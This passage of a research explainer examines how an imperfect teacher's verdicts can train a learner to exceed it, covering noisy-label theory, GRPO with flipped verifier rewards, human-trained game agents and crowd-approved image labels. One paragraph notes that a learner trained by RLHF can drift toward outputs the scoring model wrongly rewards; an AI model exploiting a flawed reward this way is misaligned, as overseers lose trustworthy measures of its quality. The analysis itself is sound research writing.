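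Generalisation, which required combining facts known to different experts, was harder. For example, one expert might know which country a person comes from and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the person's country. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions where one expert knew both steps. On new questions that required knowledge from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with about 20% for simple guessing strategies based on which words occurred together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

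Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this makes the problem one of selection again, because the model can then look up two facts, each known to some expert. The simulated experts in this experiment made no mistakes, so the improvement came from combining their knowledge rather than correcting their errors.

None of the three routes covers "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues also caution that their chess result is no evidence that a model could devise solutions that a human expert could not.

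### Copying answers and learning from verdicts

All of these learners copied people's answers, and the results show that a learner trained on a person's mistakes won't necessarily repeat them all. None of the learners received verdicts on its own answers, so the results don't show that repeatedly training a learner on such verdicts would have the same effect.

One advantage of verdicts over copying is that they can reward an answer that hardly anyone would have given. The club player's verdicts could teach a chess program to prefer a queen sacrifice that it had rarely tried. If only 1% of players found that move, a model trained to copy their games and sampled at low temperature would never play it, because it would pick the most common move.

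The lens model gives some reason to hope that the scoring model in reinforcement learning from human feedback will be more consistent than the people it imitates. But the learner's outputs depend on the scores, so they can drift towards cases where the scoring model is wrong. The studies of bootstrapping avoided this difficulty because the formula didn't influence the cases it scored, as with the doctor's formula, which had no effect on the patients' blood pressure.

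## How accurate verdicts must be for the learner to improve

If a teacher's mistakes are random, verdicts that are only slightly better than chance can make the learner more accurate than the teacher. Learning is slower than it would be with more accurate verdicts, sometimes much slower. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from noisy examples*, proved an early version of this result for labels.

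In Angluin and Laird's model, every example starts with a correct yes/no label, and noise then flips each label independently with probability η. If η is below one half, a learner with enough examples can get as close to perfect accuracy as desired, with as high a probability as desired. The same holds for verdicts on yes/no questions, because calling the answer "yes" wrong amounts to giving the label "no". A judge who errs with probability η on both right and wrong outputs has J = 1 − 2η.

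The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If η = 0.2, the correct rule disagrees with only the flipped labels, which are 20% of the total. A rule that is wrong about 10% of the examples disagrees with 26% of the labels. With enough examples, the learner can tell the two rules apart by counting disagreements, but the gap is 6 percentage points, compared with 10 without noise. At η = 0.4, the gap is only 2 points.

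If each verdict has probability η of being wrong, the difference between a wrong rule's rate of disagreement with the verdicts and the correct rule's is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples as it would with perfect verdicts. That is about 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2, 25 times at η = 0.4 and 2,500 times at η = 0.49. At η = 0.5 the verdicts are random, and above that the rule that disagrees with them least is the opposite of the correct one.

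A teacher who gets 60% of yes/no questions right and makes mistakes at random has an error rate of η = 0.4. With 25 times the data, that teacher's labels could train a nearly perfect learner. This is possible because one rule covers many questions, so correct labels on some questions outweigh mistakes on others, even if the teacher sees each question only once.

The learner doesn't need to know η in advance. Angluin and Laird show how to estimate it from the data, given only that it is below one half. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is harder, because it can take an impractical amount of computation. Angluin and Laird give an efficient method for one family of logical formulas. The guarantee also requires the correct rule to be among those the learner considers. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* describes random mislabelling as "benign" compared with malicious mislabelling.

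### Approving and retraining

A learner that retrains on its own approved outputs can improve much faster than these figures suggest, because retraining changes the outputs the teacher judges next. The example teacher approves 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers per wrong one) are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times higher among approved outputs than among all outputs. If retraining makes the learner reproduce the mixture of approved outputs, its odds are multiplied by 4.5 each round.

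A learner that starts at 50% accuracy has odds of 1. After one round the odds are 4.5, or 82% accuracy. Accuracy reaches 95% after two rounds and 99% after three. A learner that starts at 1% needs six rounds to reach 99%. Both learners pass the teacher's own accuracy of 60%, which the calculation doesn't use.

The odds rise whenever the true positive rate is higher than the false positive rate, that is, whenever J > 0. But J doesn't determine how fast they rise. A judge who approves 80% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones also has J = 0.7, but multiplies the odds by 8 and would take the 50% learner to 89% in one round. With J = 0.1, going from 50% to 99% takes 23 rounds if the two rates are 55% and 45%, but 39 rounds if they are 90% and 80%. Wrongly approved outputs add errors to the training data, while wrongly rejected ones only make it smaller.

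The calculation makes three strong assumptions. The teacher's errors must be independent and redrawn every round, so that a wrong answer approved in one round has only a 20% chance of approval in the next. The two rates must stay fixed as the learner improves. Retraining must reproduce the approved outputs exactly, with no loss of accuracy when the learner moves to new questions.

It also applies to each question separately, so average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the 50% learner is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy then rises to 65%, 84% and 95% over three rounds, which is slower than if every question had started at 50%. If the learner instead always gets half the questions right and the rest wrong, its average is still 50%, but approval and retraining change nothing.

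### The sign of J

Reinforcement learning uses rejections as well as approvals, and for this case Rad and colleagues derive a threshold at J = 0. The derivation follows the probability *a* that the learner answers a given question correctly. The judge approves a share q of the learner's answers:

q = FPR + J·a

GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). Right answers have an average score of TPR and wrong ones an average score of FPR. After the subtraction and division, the average weight of a right answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ. The learner's accuracy then changes at the rate

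da/dt = k·(J/σ)·a²·(1 − a)²

where k is a positive constant that depends on the size of the training steps. The factor a(1 − a) appears twice. It enters once because the learner needs both right and wrong answers to compare, and again because a learner that is nearly certain of its answer barely changes its behaviour after a single update.

Every factor except J is positive, so accuracy climbs towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. If J is zero, accuracy has no systematic trend, but it still drifts because of chance in which answers the learner samples. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J stays positive, noise changes how quickly the learner improves but not its final accuracy.

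According to the equation, a learner that is right 50% of the time improves with the example teacher at about 70% of the speed it would with a perfect judge. This falls to 45% at 95% accuracy and 23% at 99%. A perfect judge rarely rejects anything from a good learner, so each rejection gets a large weight. The example teacher still rejects 10% of the good learner's right outputs, and these mistaken rejections outnumber the rejections of wrong outputs. In the long run, training ten times as long cuts the remaining errors by a factor of about ten if the judge ever rejects right outputs, and by a factor of about a hundred if the judge never does.

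The equation describes average movement and leaves out random variation from sampling, so its speed is roughly proportional to J, while Angluin and Laird's data requirement grows as 1/J². When J is small, the useful part of each update is small compared with the random variation around it, and averaging out that variation takes many more verdicts.

The "rate, not fate" result also depends on letting the learner move freely. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, accuracy settles where the push from the verdicts balances the pull of the penalty. If J is positive, this point is above the reference model's accuracy but below 100%. Noise in the verdicts weakens their push, which lowers the learner's final accuracy, and more training doesn't make up for it.

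### Testing the threshold

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Automatic tests judged the programs, and the researchers flipped the results at random to produce different values of J. They trained the learner on 10,239 problems and measured its accuracy on 594 others, using unflipped test results as ground truth. The learner wrote eight programs for each training problem and went through the training set twice, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point. Each figure below is the average of five runs. Before training, the learner solved about 12.8% of the problems on its first attempt.

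| J | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The judge with the example teacher's rates produced a gain of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for the perfect judge. Even a judge that approved 70% of wrong programs improved the learner somewhat.

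The speed of change fits the theory less well. With J = −0.1 the learner lost almost all its ability, while J = 0.3 produced gains of only 2 or 3 points, although the theory predicts slower change when J is closer to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the deteriorating learner wrote increasingly long answers. The training software cut these off and scored them as failures even when they might have been right, which would have pushed the real J below −0.1. The experiment also does not show that different positive values of J lead to the same final accuracy, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the learners were still far from perfect and their accuracies differed widely.

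In the two rows with J = 0.3, approving wrong programs seems to do more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their long-run rates, but those rates imply that wrongful rejection does more harm. The equation offers a better explanation. For a learner that is right 12.8% of the time, it predicts about 2.3 times faster progress with the judge who never approves a wrong program than with the judge who approves 70% of them. The two judges are equally good when the learner is right 50% of the time, and above that the second judge is better. False approvals are therefore worse for a learner that is mostly wrong, but the experiment gives no reason to think they are worse for one that is mostly right.

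### Answers the learner never gives

The learner needs *coverage*, which means that it produces the right answer at least some of the time. Without coverage, the teacher has no right answers to approve. When *a* is zero, the rate of change is also zero, however good the judge is. Likewise, in the approve-and-retrain loop, odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

In practice, low coverage can be almost as bad as none. If the learner finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts each time it sees the question, those eight have a 0.8% chance of including the right answer. The example teacher's mistakes make this worse, because out of 1,000 attempts it would approve about 200 wrong answers and at most one right one. The odds of a right answer still rise by a factor of 4.5 on average, but a learner that produces no right answers in a round may lose the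 ability to produce them at all.

Random guessing helps only when there are few possible answers. Li and colleagues used it to keep their question-answering learner from getting stuck. Their questions about stories of people moving between rooms have only a handful of plausible answers, but their film questions draw on about 75,000 names and other items. A random guess among those would almost never be right, and a randomly typed computer program is far less likely to work.

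Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen lines of reasoning a model already has, but can't reliably extend the model's abilities beyond them. Their conclusion is clearest for a single question in isolation, which is what their equation describes. A learner trained on many questions may get better at one because of verdicts on another, and so start giving answers it never gave before.

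Training can also narrow the range of answers the learner gives. If a question has several right answers, the theory predicts that the one the learner gave most often at the start will replace the others, even though the judge approves them all equally. The learner becomes more reliable on its first attempt but gains less from making many attempts.

### A sweep of error rates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, testing 25 combinations with each rate between 5% and 50%. They trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 others. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with accurate test results raised its best score to 0.900 on average.

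Where the two rates were equal, the best score was 0.892 at J = 0.9, 0.899 at J = 0.7, 0.869 at J = 0.4, 0.851 at J = 0.2 and 0.781 at J = 0. The learner's score fell very little until the verdicts became quite poor. The score at J = 0 is puzzling because the learner should learn nothing from such a judge, yet 0.781 is far above the untrained score.

The feedback still contained useful information, which probably explains part of this result. The researchers never flipped the penalty for answers that lacked a properly marked block of code. Early in training the model often failed to finish an answer within its length limit, so it could gain a lot just by learning to deliver code in the required form. Each score is also the best that its run reached, which favours runs that fluctuate. Every cell of the sweep used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run, so the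 sweep doesn't show how much the results would vary between seeds.

In separate runs with several seeds, Plesner and colleagues flipped all the test results for a problem together, with a single probability. Four runs with a 50% chance of flipping gave a lower figure, an average of 0.599, and varied widely. That average is still above 0.487, but it is closer to what the theory predicts and to Rad and colleagues' gain of 0.6 points at J = 0. The average was 0.817 with a 40% chance of flipping and 0.880 with a 30% chance, where J = 0.4.

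The sweep can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm because it, too, applied each error to a whole group of answers at once. Depending on chance, the comparison between right and wrong answers in a group stayed intact, reversed, or disappeared because every answer got the same score. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probabilities of these three results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) lists the paper by Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to prioritize a judge's precision (the share of approved outputs that are right), but Plesner and colleagues say their design can't support such a general preference.

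Errors that affect one answer at a time may matter more for human teachers, because a tired rater doesn't usually reverse every verdict on a question. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results for 10% of individual answers, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they flipped 10% of whole groups. A flipped group still ranks its answers consistently, though sometimes in the wrong order, while individual flips scramble the order within the group. The comparison uses two runs for the individual flips and six for the groups.

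Repetition may also help explain why the learner tolerates noise. The training settings that Plesner and colleagues report imply that each learner went through its 374 problems about 33 times, with new errors each time. Rad and colleagues' learner saw each problem twice. With more passes, random errors have more chances to cancel out, which fits the idea that noise mainly slows learning. Having a person judge answers to the same problem 33 times would be expensive, and the person might repeat the same mistakes.

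### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, the learner's updates can allow for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives two methods. The "backward" correction replaces each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − FPR)/J

For the example teacher, an approval becomes a score of about +1.14 and a rejection about −0.29. A right output is approved 90% of the time and rejected 10% of the time, so its score averages exactly 1. A wrong output's score averages exactly 0. These averages are correct, even though no single score equals 1 or 0. But the gap between the two scores is 1/J, so a judge with J = 0.1 would produce scores 10 points apart, and individual verdicts would push the learner sharply back and forth.

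The "forward" correction needs only the teacher's false negative rate, which is 10% in the example. It gives approved outputs a weight of +0.1 and rejected outputs a weight of −0.9. The weight averages zero for a right output and −0.7, which is −J, for a wrong one. On average, the learner therefore moves in the right direction, by becoming less likely to produce wrong outputs.

Neither correction has any effect if applied before GRPO's usual normalization, which subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the scores, and normalization removes both changes. Both methods therefore put the corrected values directly into the update.

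They tested the corrections on mathematics problems, with answer-checking programs as judges. In one experiment they made the judge reject 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and approve 20% of wrong answers in every format. J was positive for both kinds of format, but the uncorrected learner's average score on six tests still fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. The corrected learners reached 31.2% and 31.9%. Rad and colleagues' threshold assumes that errors are fresh, whereas in this experiment the same answer always received the same verdict. The fall therefore doesn't refute the threshold, but it does show that a positive J isn't enough when that assumption fails.

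The gains were smaller when the errors came from a real answer checker. The researchers had a small language model recheck some of the answers the checker had rejected, and used its decisions to estimate the checker's false negative rate. With the forward correction, four learners finished 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points above learners trained on the checker's verdicts alone. Training on a language model's verdicts alone worked less well than training on the checker's, and left one learner less accurate than before training.

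The estimated error rates don't have to be exact. When the true false negative rate was 20%, the forward correction worked about equally well with assumed rates close to that figure. The backward correction did worse when the assumed noise was too high, because that makes the assumed J too small and the corrected scores too extreme. For a human teacher, someone would still need to estimate the rates, for instance by checking a sample of the teacher's verdicts against ground truth.

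### How general the pattern is

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic judges, published up to September 2026, and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they describe, a model that started at 4.8% on a set of mathematics problems reached 75.9% when no rewards were flipped and 72.0% when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped. With 50% flipped, where J = 0, the model didn't learn.

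There are exceptions on both sides of the threshold. In the same study, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers flipped 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4. In a different study, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so Rad and colleagues' theory would roughly predict lower final accuracy.

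By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same set of mathematics problems when trained with entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen's earlier training included many of the test problems. Gains at J = 0 are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful from the verdicts.

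Real judges may need to be considerably better than the threshold suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the learner worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The example teacher's accuracy is almost entirely between these figures, ranging from 80% to 90% depending on how often the learner is right. The comparison is loose, because a judge's accuracy doesn't determine J and the judges' errors may not have been random. The review also covers a narrow range of learners, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

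The experiments with controlled error rates all used a machine checker's verdicts with mistakes added. They show how errors of a chosen rate and pattern affect the learner, but not whether people's errors have that pattern.

Li and colleagues' dialogue study, ten years older, also used a script in its main experiments, but it ran the approve-and-retrain loop for several rounds. The learner was right 74% of the time after the first round and needed five more to reach 98%. By the odds calculation, it should have been perfect after one round, because the script never rewarded a wrong answer.

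The difference probably comes from the assumption that retraining loses nothing on new questions. In the first round the learner was guessing, so it had only a few lucky answers to learn from. Once it was right 74% of the time, the script would have rewarded about half of its right answers, giving it many more correct examples for the next round. Repeated rounds therefore helped even though the script approved no wrong answers.

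## When judging an answer is easier than giving one

As long as J is above zero and mistakes are random, a teacher who could answer none of the questions might in principle still train an excellent learner. Whether people can do this in practice depends on how much easier they find judging an answer than giving one, which varies widely from task to task.

### Measuring the gap

Accuracy at answering and accuracy at judging need care to compare because chance alone produces different scores. Guessing among ten options gives 10% correct answers, while tossing a coin gives 50% correct verdicts. A teacher who gets 60% of answers and 65% of verdicts right may therefore be rather good at answering and poor at judging.

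A fairer comparison is with a teacher who answers each question first, then approves only outputs that match their own answer. If the questions are open-ended, two wrong answers rarely match, so a teacher who answers 60% of questions correctly would approve 60% of right outputs and almost no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.6. The *gap between judging and answering* is a teacher's actual J minus the J that teacher would get by matching on the same questions. For the example teacher, the gap is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

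Even from a gap this small, we can infer something about the questions the teacher can't answer. Suppose the right outputs and the wrong outputs both divide 60:40 between questions the teacher would get right and questions they would get wrong. If the teacher judges perfectly on the first group, J there is 1, so for J to be 0.7 overall, it must average (0.7 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.25 on the second. If the teacher is less than perfect on the first group, J on the second must be higher still. Either way, the teacher's verdicts favour right answers, on average, even where the teacher's own answer would be wrong, though they may not do so for every kind of question in that group.

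The matching method works less well when there are only a few options, because the teacher and the learner may give the same wrong answer. If p is the teacher's answer accuracy and m is the chance that two wrong answers match, the method gives J = p − (1 − p)·m, as long as the teacher's mistakes and the learner's are unrelated. For a teacher with p = 0.6, J is 0.47 with four equally tempting options and 0.2 on yes/no questions.

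### A Sudoku, a forecast and a long argument

The gap can be large, zero or negative. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how each case arises.

| Task | Correct answers | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | J | J from matching | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 20% | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.20 | +0.76 |
| Yes/no forecast | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
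| 50-step argument | 61% | 61% | 31% | 0.30 | 0.61 | −0.31 |

A solved Sudoku has each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Solving a hard puzzle might take an hour. Someone who has never solved one can check a solution in a couple of minutes by looking over the 27 rows, columns and boxes and making sure that the printed digits haven't changed.

A forecast gives the teacher nothing comparable to check. If the learner predicts that a certain party will win next year's election, the teacher can only compare that with their own expectation, and calling the prediction "wrong" amounts to making the opposite forecast. The teacher could wait for the election, but would then be reporting the outcome rather than judging the forecast. The gap might be above zero if the learner gives reasons that remind the teacher of something important, or below zero if the reasons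 are persuasive but bad. Even with a gap of zero, the learner could still outperform its teacher, because J is still 0.2 and random mistakes cancel out over enough verdicts.

The last row describes a long argument that ends in a number. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of steps has a 61% chance of getting all 50 right. Suppose the same person reads an argument by the learner, wrongly objects to 1% of its sound steps and notices a flawed step half the time. They will approve 61% of sound arguments and 31% of those with a single flaw. They would judge better by working out the number themselves and comparing it with the learner's, but that takes as long as doing the task. A negative gap is therefore most likely when the teacher has time to read the work but not to redo it.

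### Training a program to bowl

The bowling experiment by Warnell and colleagues is the most direct test with human teachers, because it also measured how well the teachers themselves could do the task. In the Atari game *Bowling*, the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. About 20 times a second, the learner received the two latest screen images and chose to move up, move down, bowl or do nothing.

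After playing two games themselves, the nine trainers practised giving feedback for 10 minutes. Each then trained a fresh learner for 15 minutes, watching it play and signalling whether its behaviour was good or bad. A session typically produced around 1,000 signals.

The learner used these signals to train a neural network that predicted the trainer's feedback on each action, and it always took the action with the highest prediction. The training did not use the game's points. Because people need time to react, the learner applied each signal to the actions of roughly the previous four seconds. It also stored every signal and kept training on old ones between new ones. The part of the network that condensed the screen images had already been trained on images from random play.

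After 15 minutes, six of the nine learners outscored their own trainers and the other three roughly matched theirs. The learners' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and the professional tester's score after 15. Warnell and colleagues graph the scores without listing them, but a later paper allows a rough estimate. *FRESH* (2020) reports that its program averaged 187 in *Bowling*, 21.4% above a human expert's score, so the expert scored about 154 out of a possible 270. If that expert was the professional tester, the average learner finished a little above 154. Several programs that learned from the game's points had scored only 35 to 70, even after days of training.

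This is good evidence that people can train a program to do something better than they can do it themselves, but the human standard was low. The trainers were not experts, and they played only two games, which gave them little chance to improve and was too few to measure their ability reliably. They might also have played better after watching the learner for 25 minutes. Some of the learner's advantage may come from steadier timing, since a person who knows where to release the ball can still press the button too late. In that respect, the learner would resemble the formula that applies a doctor's policy more consistently than the doctor does.

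### Why *Bowling* is a favourable case

In *Bowling*, the quality of a throw is visible within seconds. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell before giving feedback. The feedback was therefore partly a report of the outcome. A trainer can count fallen pins without understanding why a throw worked, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where a good action is hard to recognise even after seeing it.

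Other features of the game help too. The pins always start in the same place, so the trainer sees similar throws many times, and occasional mistaken signals can cancel out. With only four actions, a beginner will soon knock down some pins by luck, which gives the trainer something to approve. The learner also doesn't have to plan far ahead, because it can repeat a throw that its trainer likes.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, concludes from this experiment that the learner's performance is "not capped by the trainers' expertise". That is fair for expertise in playing *Bowling*, but the experiment didn't vary the trainers' expertise in judging. The U.S. Army, in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, went further and described the learners' performance as "superhuman". The learners did beat a professional tester on average, but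 one tester's score is weak evidence about human ability in general.

Evidence from other games is mixed. *FRESH* also matched an expert in the Atari game *Skiing* but did not do better. It combined human feedback with standard reinforcement learning, which usually trains on a game's own points, so its scores are weaker evidence of what a learner can achieve from verdicts alone.

In *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), 50 people trained learners on three games, using a version of Deep TAMER that handles continuous actions. Training lasted 5 minutes for simplified bowling and 10 minutes each for hide-and-seek and for finding treasure in a maze. The study compared the learners with standard reinforcement learning given the same training time, not with the trainers' own play.

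Learners taught by the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests beat standard reinforcement learning by an average of 10 points at bowling. They also learned faster in the treasure game. They did no better at hide-and-seek, where the learner had to catch an opponent that moved around and fled, and where it was hardest to tell whether a single move was good. Zhang, Ji and Chen conclude that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks.

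Trainers who did better on tests of spatial reasoning and of predicting movement tended to produce better treasure hunters, and those with faster reflexes tended to produce better seekers. Late feedback can reward or punish the wrong action, which would explain the link with reflexes. These are correlations in one exploratory study, but they suggest that a teacher's skill can limit the learner by affecting the quality of the verdicts, even if the learner ends up playing better than the teacher.

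### Crowd workers and species names

A bowling trainer can see the pins fall, but someone who doesn't know birds has no such visible result to judge by when a program identifies one as a red-headed woodpecker. In *Towards Professional Level Crowd Annotation of Expert Domain Data*, Wang and Vasconcelos tested whether crowd workers without specialist knowledge could still give useful verdicts on such labels.

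They first trained an image classifier on a small set of photographs with expert labels, then used it to propose labels for other photographs. A worker saw each new photograph beside three examples of the proposed species and one example each of three similar species, with shading on the regions that the classifier found ambiguous. The worker could agree, disagree or answer "I don't know". Photographs with agreed labels joined the training set and the classifier was retrained to propose more labels, in an approve-and-retrain loop with people as the judges.

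| Classifier's training data | Accuracy on 100 bird species | Accuracy on 200 kinds of fungi |
|---|---|---|
| Small set of expert labels | 58.7% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus the best fully automatic method | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| The same, plus labels that crowd workers approved | 68.6% | 60.0% |
| Expert labels for every photograph | 84.5% | 73.3% |

The workers' verdicts closed 38% of the performance gap between classifiers trained on a few expert labels and those trained on a full set for birds, and 32% for fungi, so they were useful but no substitute for experts. Each verdict cost one cent per image. Wang and Vasconcelos estimated from simulations that $800 spent on a mix of expert labels and crowd verdicts would produce as good a bird classifier as $1,700 spent on expert labels alone, assuming that an expert charges a dollar per label.

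Most of the workers could presumably have named very few of the 100 birds. If so, the classifier was already better than they were before it received any verdicts, thanks to its expert labels, and their verdicts still improved it by 10 points. But much of the knowledge behind those verdicts came from the expert-labelled examples on the screen. The workers contributed an ability to compare pictures. When Wang and Vasconcelos asked about a species by name alone, without examples or shading, 60.1% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 74.3% for the full version, and the classifier barely improved, to 59.2%.

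No workers in the study named the species unaided, so it doesn't measure the gap directly. The closest comparison involves workers who learned to tell five species apart and then labelled photographs from memory. On butterflies, their labels were 77.1% accurate, compared with 73.6% for workers who judged the classifier's proposals. On gulls, which are harder to tell apart, labelling from memory was less accurate than judging, at 68.3% compared with 74.1%. The retrained classifiers showed the same pattern. Labelling from memory led to 77.5% accuracy on butterflies and 60.2% on gulls, while judging led to 73.0% and 63.3%.

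The labelling figures should be compared with some caution, because a guess among five species is right 20% of the time, while a guessed verdict is right about half the time. The classifiers' accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that verdicts are more useful than answers when the categories are hard to remember, but not always.

The workers' accuracy also changed during training, whereas the odds calculation in "How accurate verdicts must be for the learner to improve" holds the judge's two rates fixed. The workers approved the easy photographs in the first rounds, which left the harder ones for later. They made more mistakes on these, and the classifier reached its best accuracy in the third of four rounds. Choosing the photographs the classifier was least sure about, a common way to reduce labelling, worked worse than choosing at random. Those photographs were also hard for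 the workers, whose verdicts on them added more errors to the training data.

A simulation by Wang and Vasconcelos suggests that people's mistakes can behave much like random errors. They measured how often workers agreed with right and wrong labels on a sample of bird photographs, then simulated workers who made independent mistakes at the same rates. With rates measured on 2,000 photographs, the simulated verdicts produced a classifier with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for real verdicts. There is little sign that the real workers consistently confused particular species, which should have done more harm than random mistakes. But the examples on the screen may have prevented that kind of confusion, so the result may not hold for people who rely on their own beliefs.

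### ImageNet's yes/no votes

ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that became the standard test for image recognition, is an older example of using people's judgements to train a program to compete with people's answers. Its creators searched the web for pictures of each category. Crowd workers then saw the pictures along with a definition of the category and voted on whether each one showed it. They could decide whether a dog fitted the description of a breed of terrier without having to name the breed from memory.

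The best-known comparison with a person comes from a yearly competition that used 1,000 of the categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog. Competitors made five guesses for each picture, and the *top-5 error* was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. One person practised on several hundred pictures and then had a top-5 error of about 5.1% on 1,500 others. In 2015, the best neural networks got theirs down to about 4.9%.

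The difference of 0.2 percentage points means little, because with 1,500 pictures, chance alone could easily have moved the person's score by a point in either direction. Networks have since become much more accurate, but the comparison has a more serious problem, which is that the votes used to train the network also determined which answers counted as correct. A network that learned the voters' habits, including their mistakes, would have had an advantage over a person who had seen fewer of their decisions.

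ImageNet also lacked the loop, because the workers voted on pictures that a search engine had found, not on a network's predictions. The approved pictures became ordinary labelled examples. The workers therefore could not respond to a network's mistakes, and a network could not drift towards pictures that they wrongly approved. ImageNet does show that people can produce labels by recognising things they would struggle to name, and that a program trained on those labels can then compete with a practised person at naming them.

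### When the judge is a weaker model

Some recent evidence points the other way. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had one language model, the *supervisor*, criticise the work of another, the *actor*. The actor wrote a solution in steps. The supervisor marked each step as correct, partly correct or incorrect and explained what was wrong. The actor then wrote a new solution given this critique, and the two models repeated the process for up to four rounds. The actor was not trained on the critiques, so the experiment tested revision at answer time.

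Chen defines *headroom* as the supervisor's accuracy when answering alone minus the actor's. Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between headroom and the actor's gain, and writes that results got worse in all three cases where the supervisor was less accurate than the actor. If so, the ability to judge would depend closely on the ability to answer, at least for language models. Chen's detailed results support this much less clearly. The table gives the actor's best score across the different limits on the number of rounds.

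| Task | Actor alone | Supervisor alone | Headroom | Actor after critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.7% | 89.2% | +77.5 | 70.0% |
| Mathematics | 11.7% | 78.3% | +66.6 | 63.3% |
| Science | 71.5% | 84.3% | +12.8 | 73.2% |
| Programming | 70.0% | 80.0% | +10.0 | 36.3% |
| Science | 71.5% | 80.1% | +8.6 | 72.2% |
| Science | 79.2% | 86.2% | +7.0 | 61.1% |
| Mathematics | 90.2% | 92.7% | +2.5 | 80.0% |
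| Mathematics | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0 | 90.0% |
| Science | 92.8% | 92.8% | 0 | 94.9% |
| Programming | 78.9% | 77.8% | −1.1 | 15.4% |
| Programming | 70.0% | 60.0% | −10.0 | 41.2% |

Only two of the 11 pairs, not three, have a supervisor less accurate than the actor. Both worked on programming. The only other programming pair also lost almost 34 points, even though its supervisor was more accurate than its actor. The losses may have more to do with programming than with weak supervisors. Chen suggests that many programming errors appear only when the code runs, and the supervisors could not test for these.

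The correlation across these 11 pairs is about 0.64, not 0.90, and it falls to about 0.1 without the top two pairs. Three pairs with positive headroom got worse, and the largest gain, 63.3 points, came from a pair without positive headroom.

That gain is doubtful. The supervisor was the same model as the actor, set to a higher reasoning effort. A simple majority vote over five of the actor's attempts scored 88.9% without a supervisor. If the actor were right 26.7% of the time, five attempts would include a right answer on at most 79% of the questions, on average, so that starting figure probably understates what the actor could do. Each score also comes from a single run, and the mathematics test had only 30 questions.

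The two pairs with the most headroom suggest that a strong supervisor can help a weak actor a great deal. But both actors finished well below their supervisors, and the supervisors could explain how to correct a mistake. Such a critique is closer to a label than to a verdict, and it becomes more useful as the supervisor gets better at answering. The experiment didn't measure how often the supervisors approved right and wrong solutions, so it can't show whether the weaker ones were also poor judges.

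Mistaken verdicts also do more harm in revision than in training. When an actor is right 90% of the time, just over half of the outputs that the example teacher rejects are right, and revision may make any of them wrong. Training can still work despite such mistakes if they are random, so a judge whose verdicts make an actor's answers worse when used to revise them one at a time might still be good enough to train it.

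## What the learner already knows before the verdicts arrive

The argument for a ceiling fails when the learner has sources of knowledge other than verdicts. A *pretrained* language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so it may need its teacher mainly to show it which task to do.

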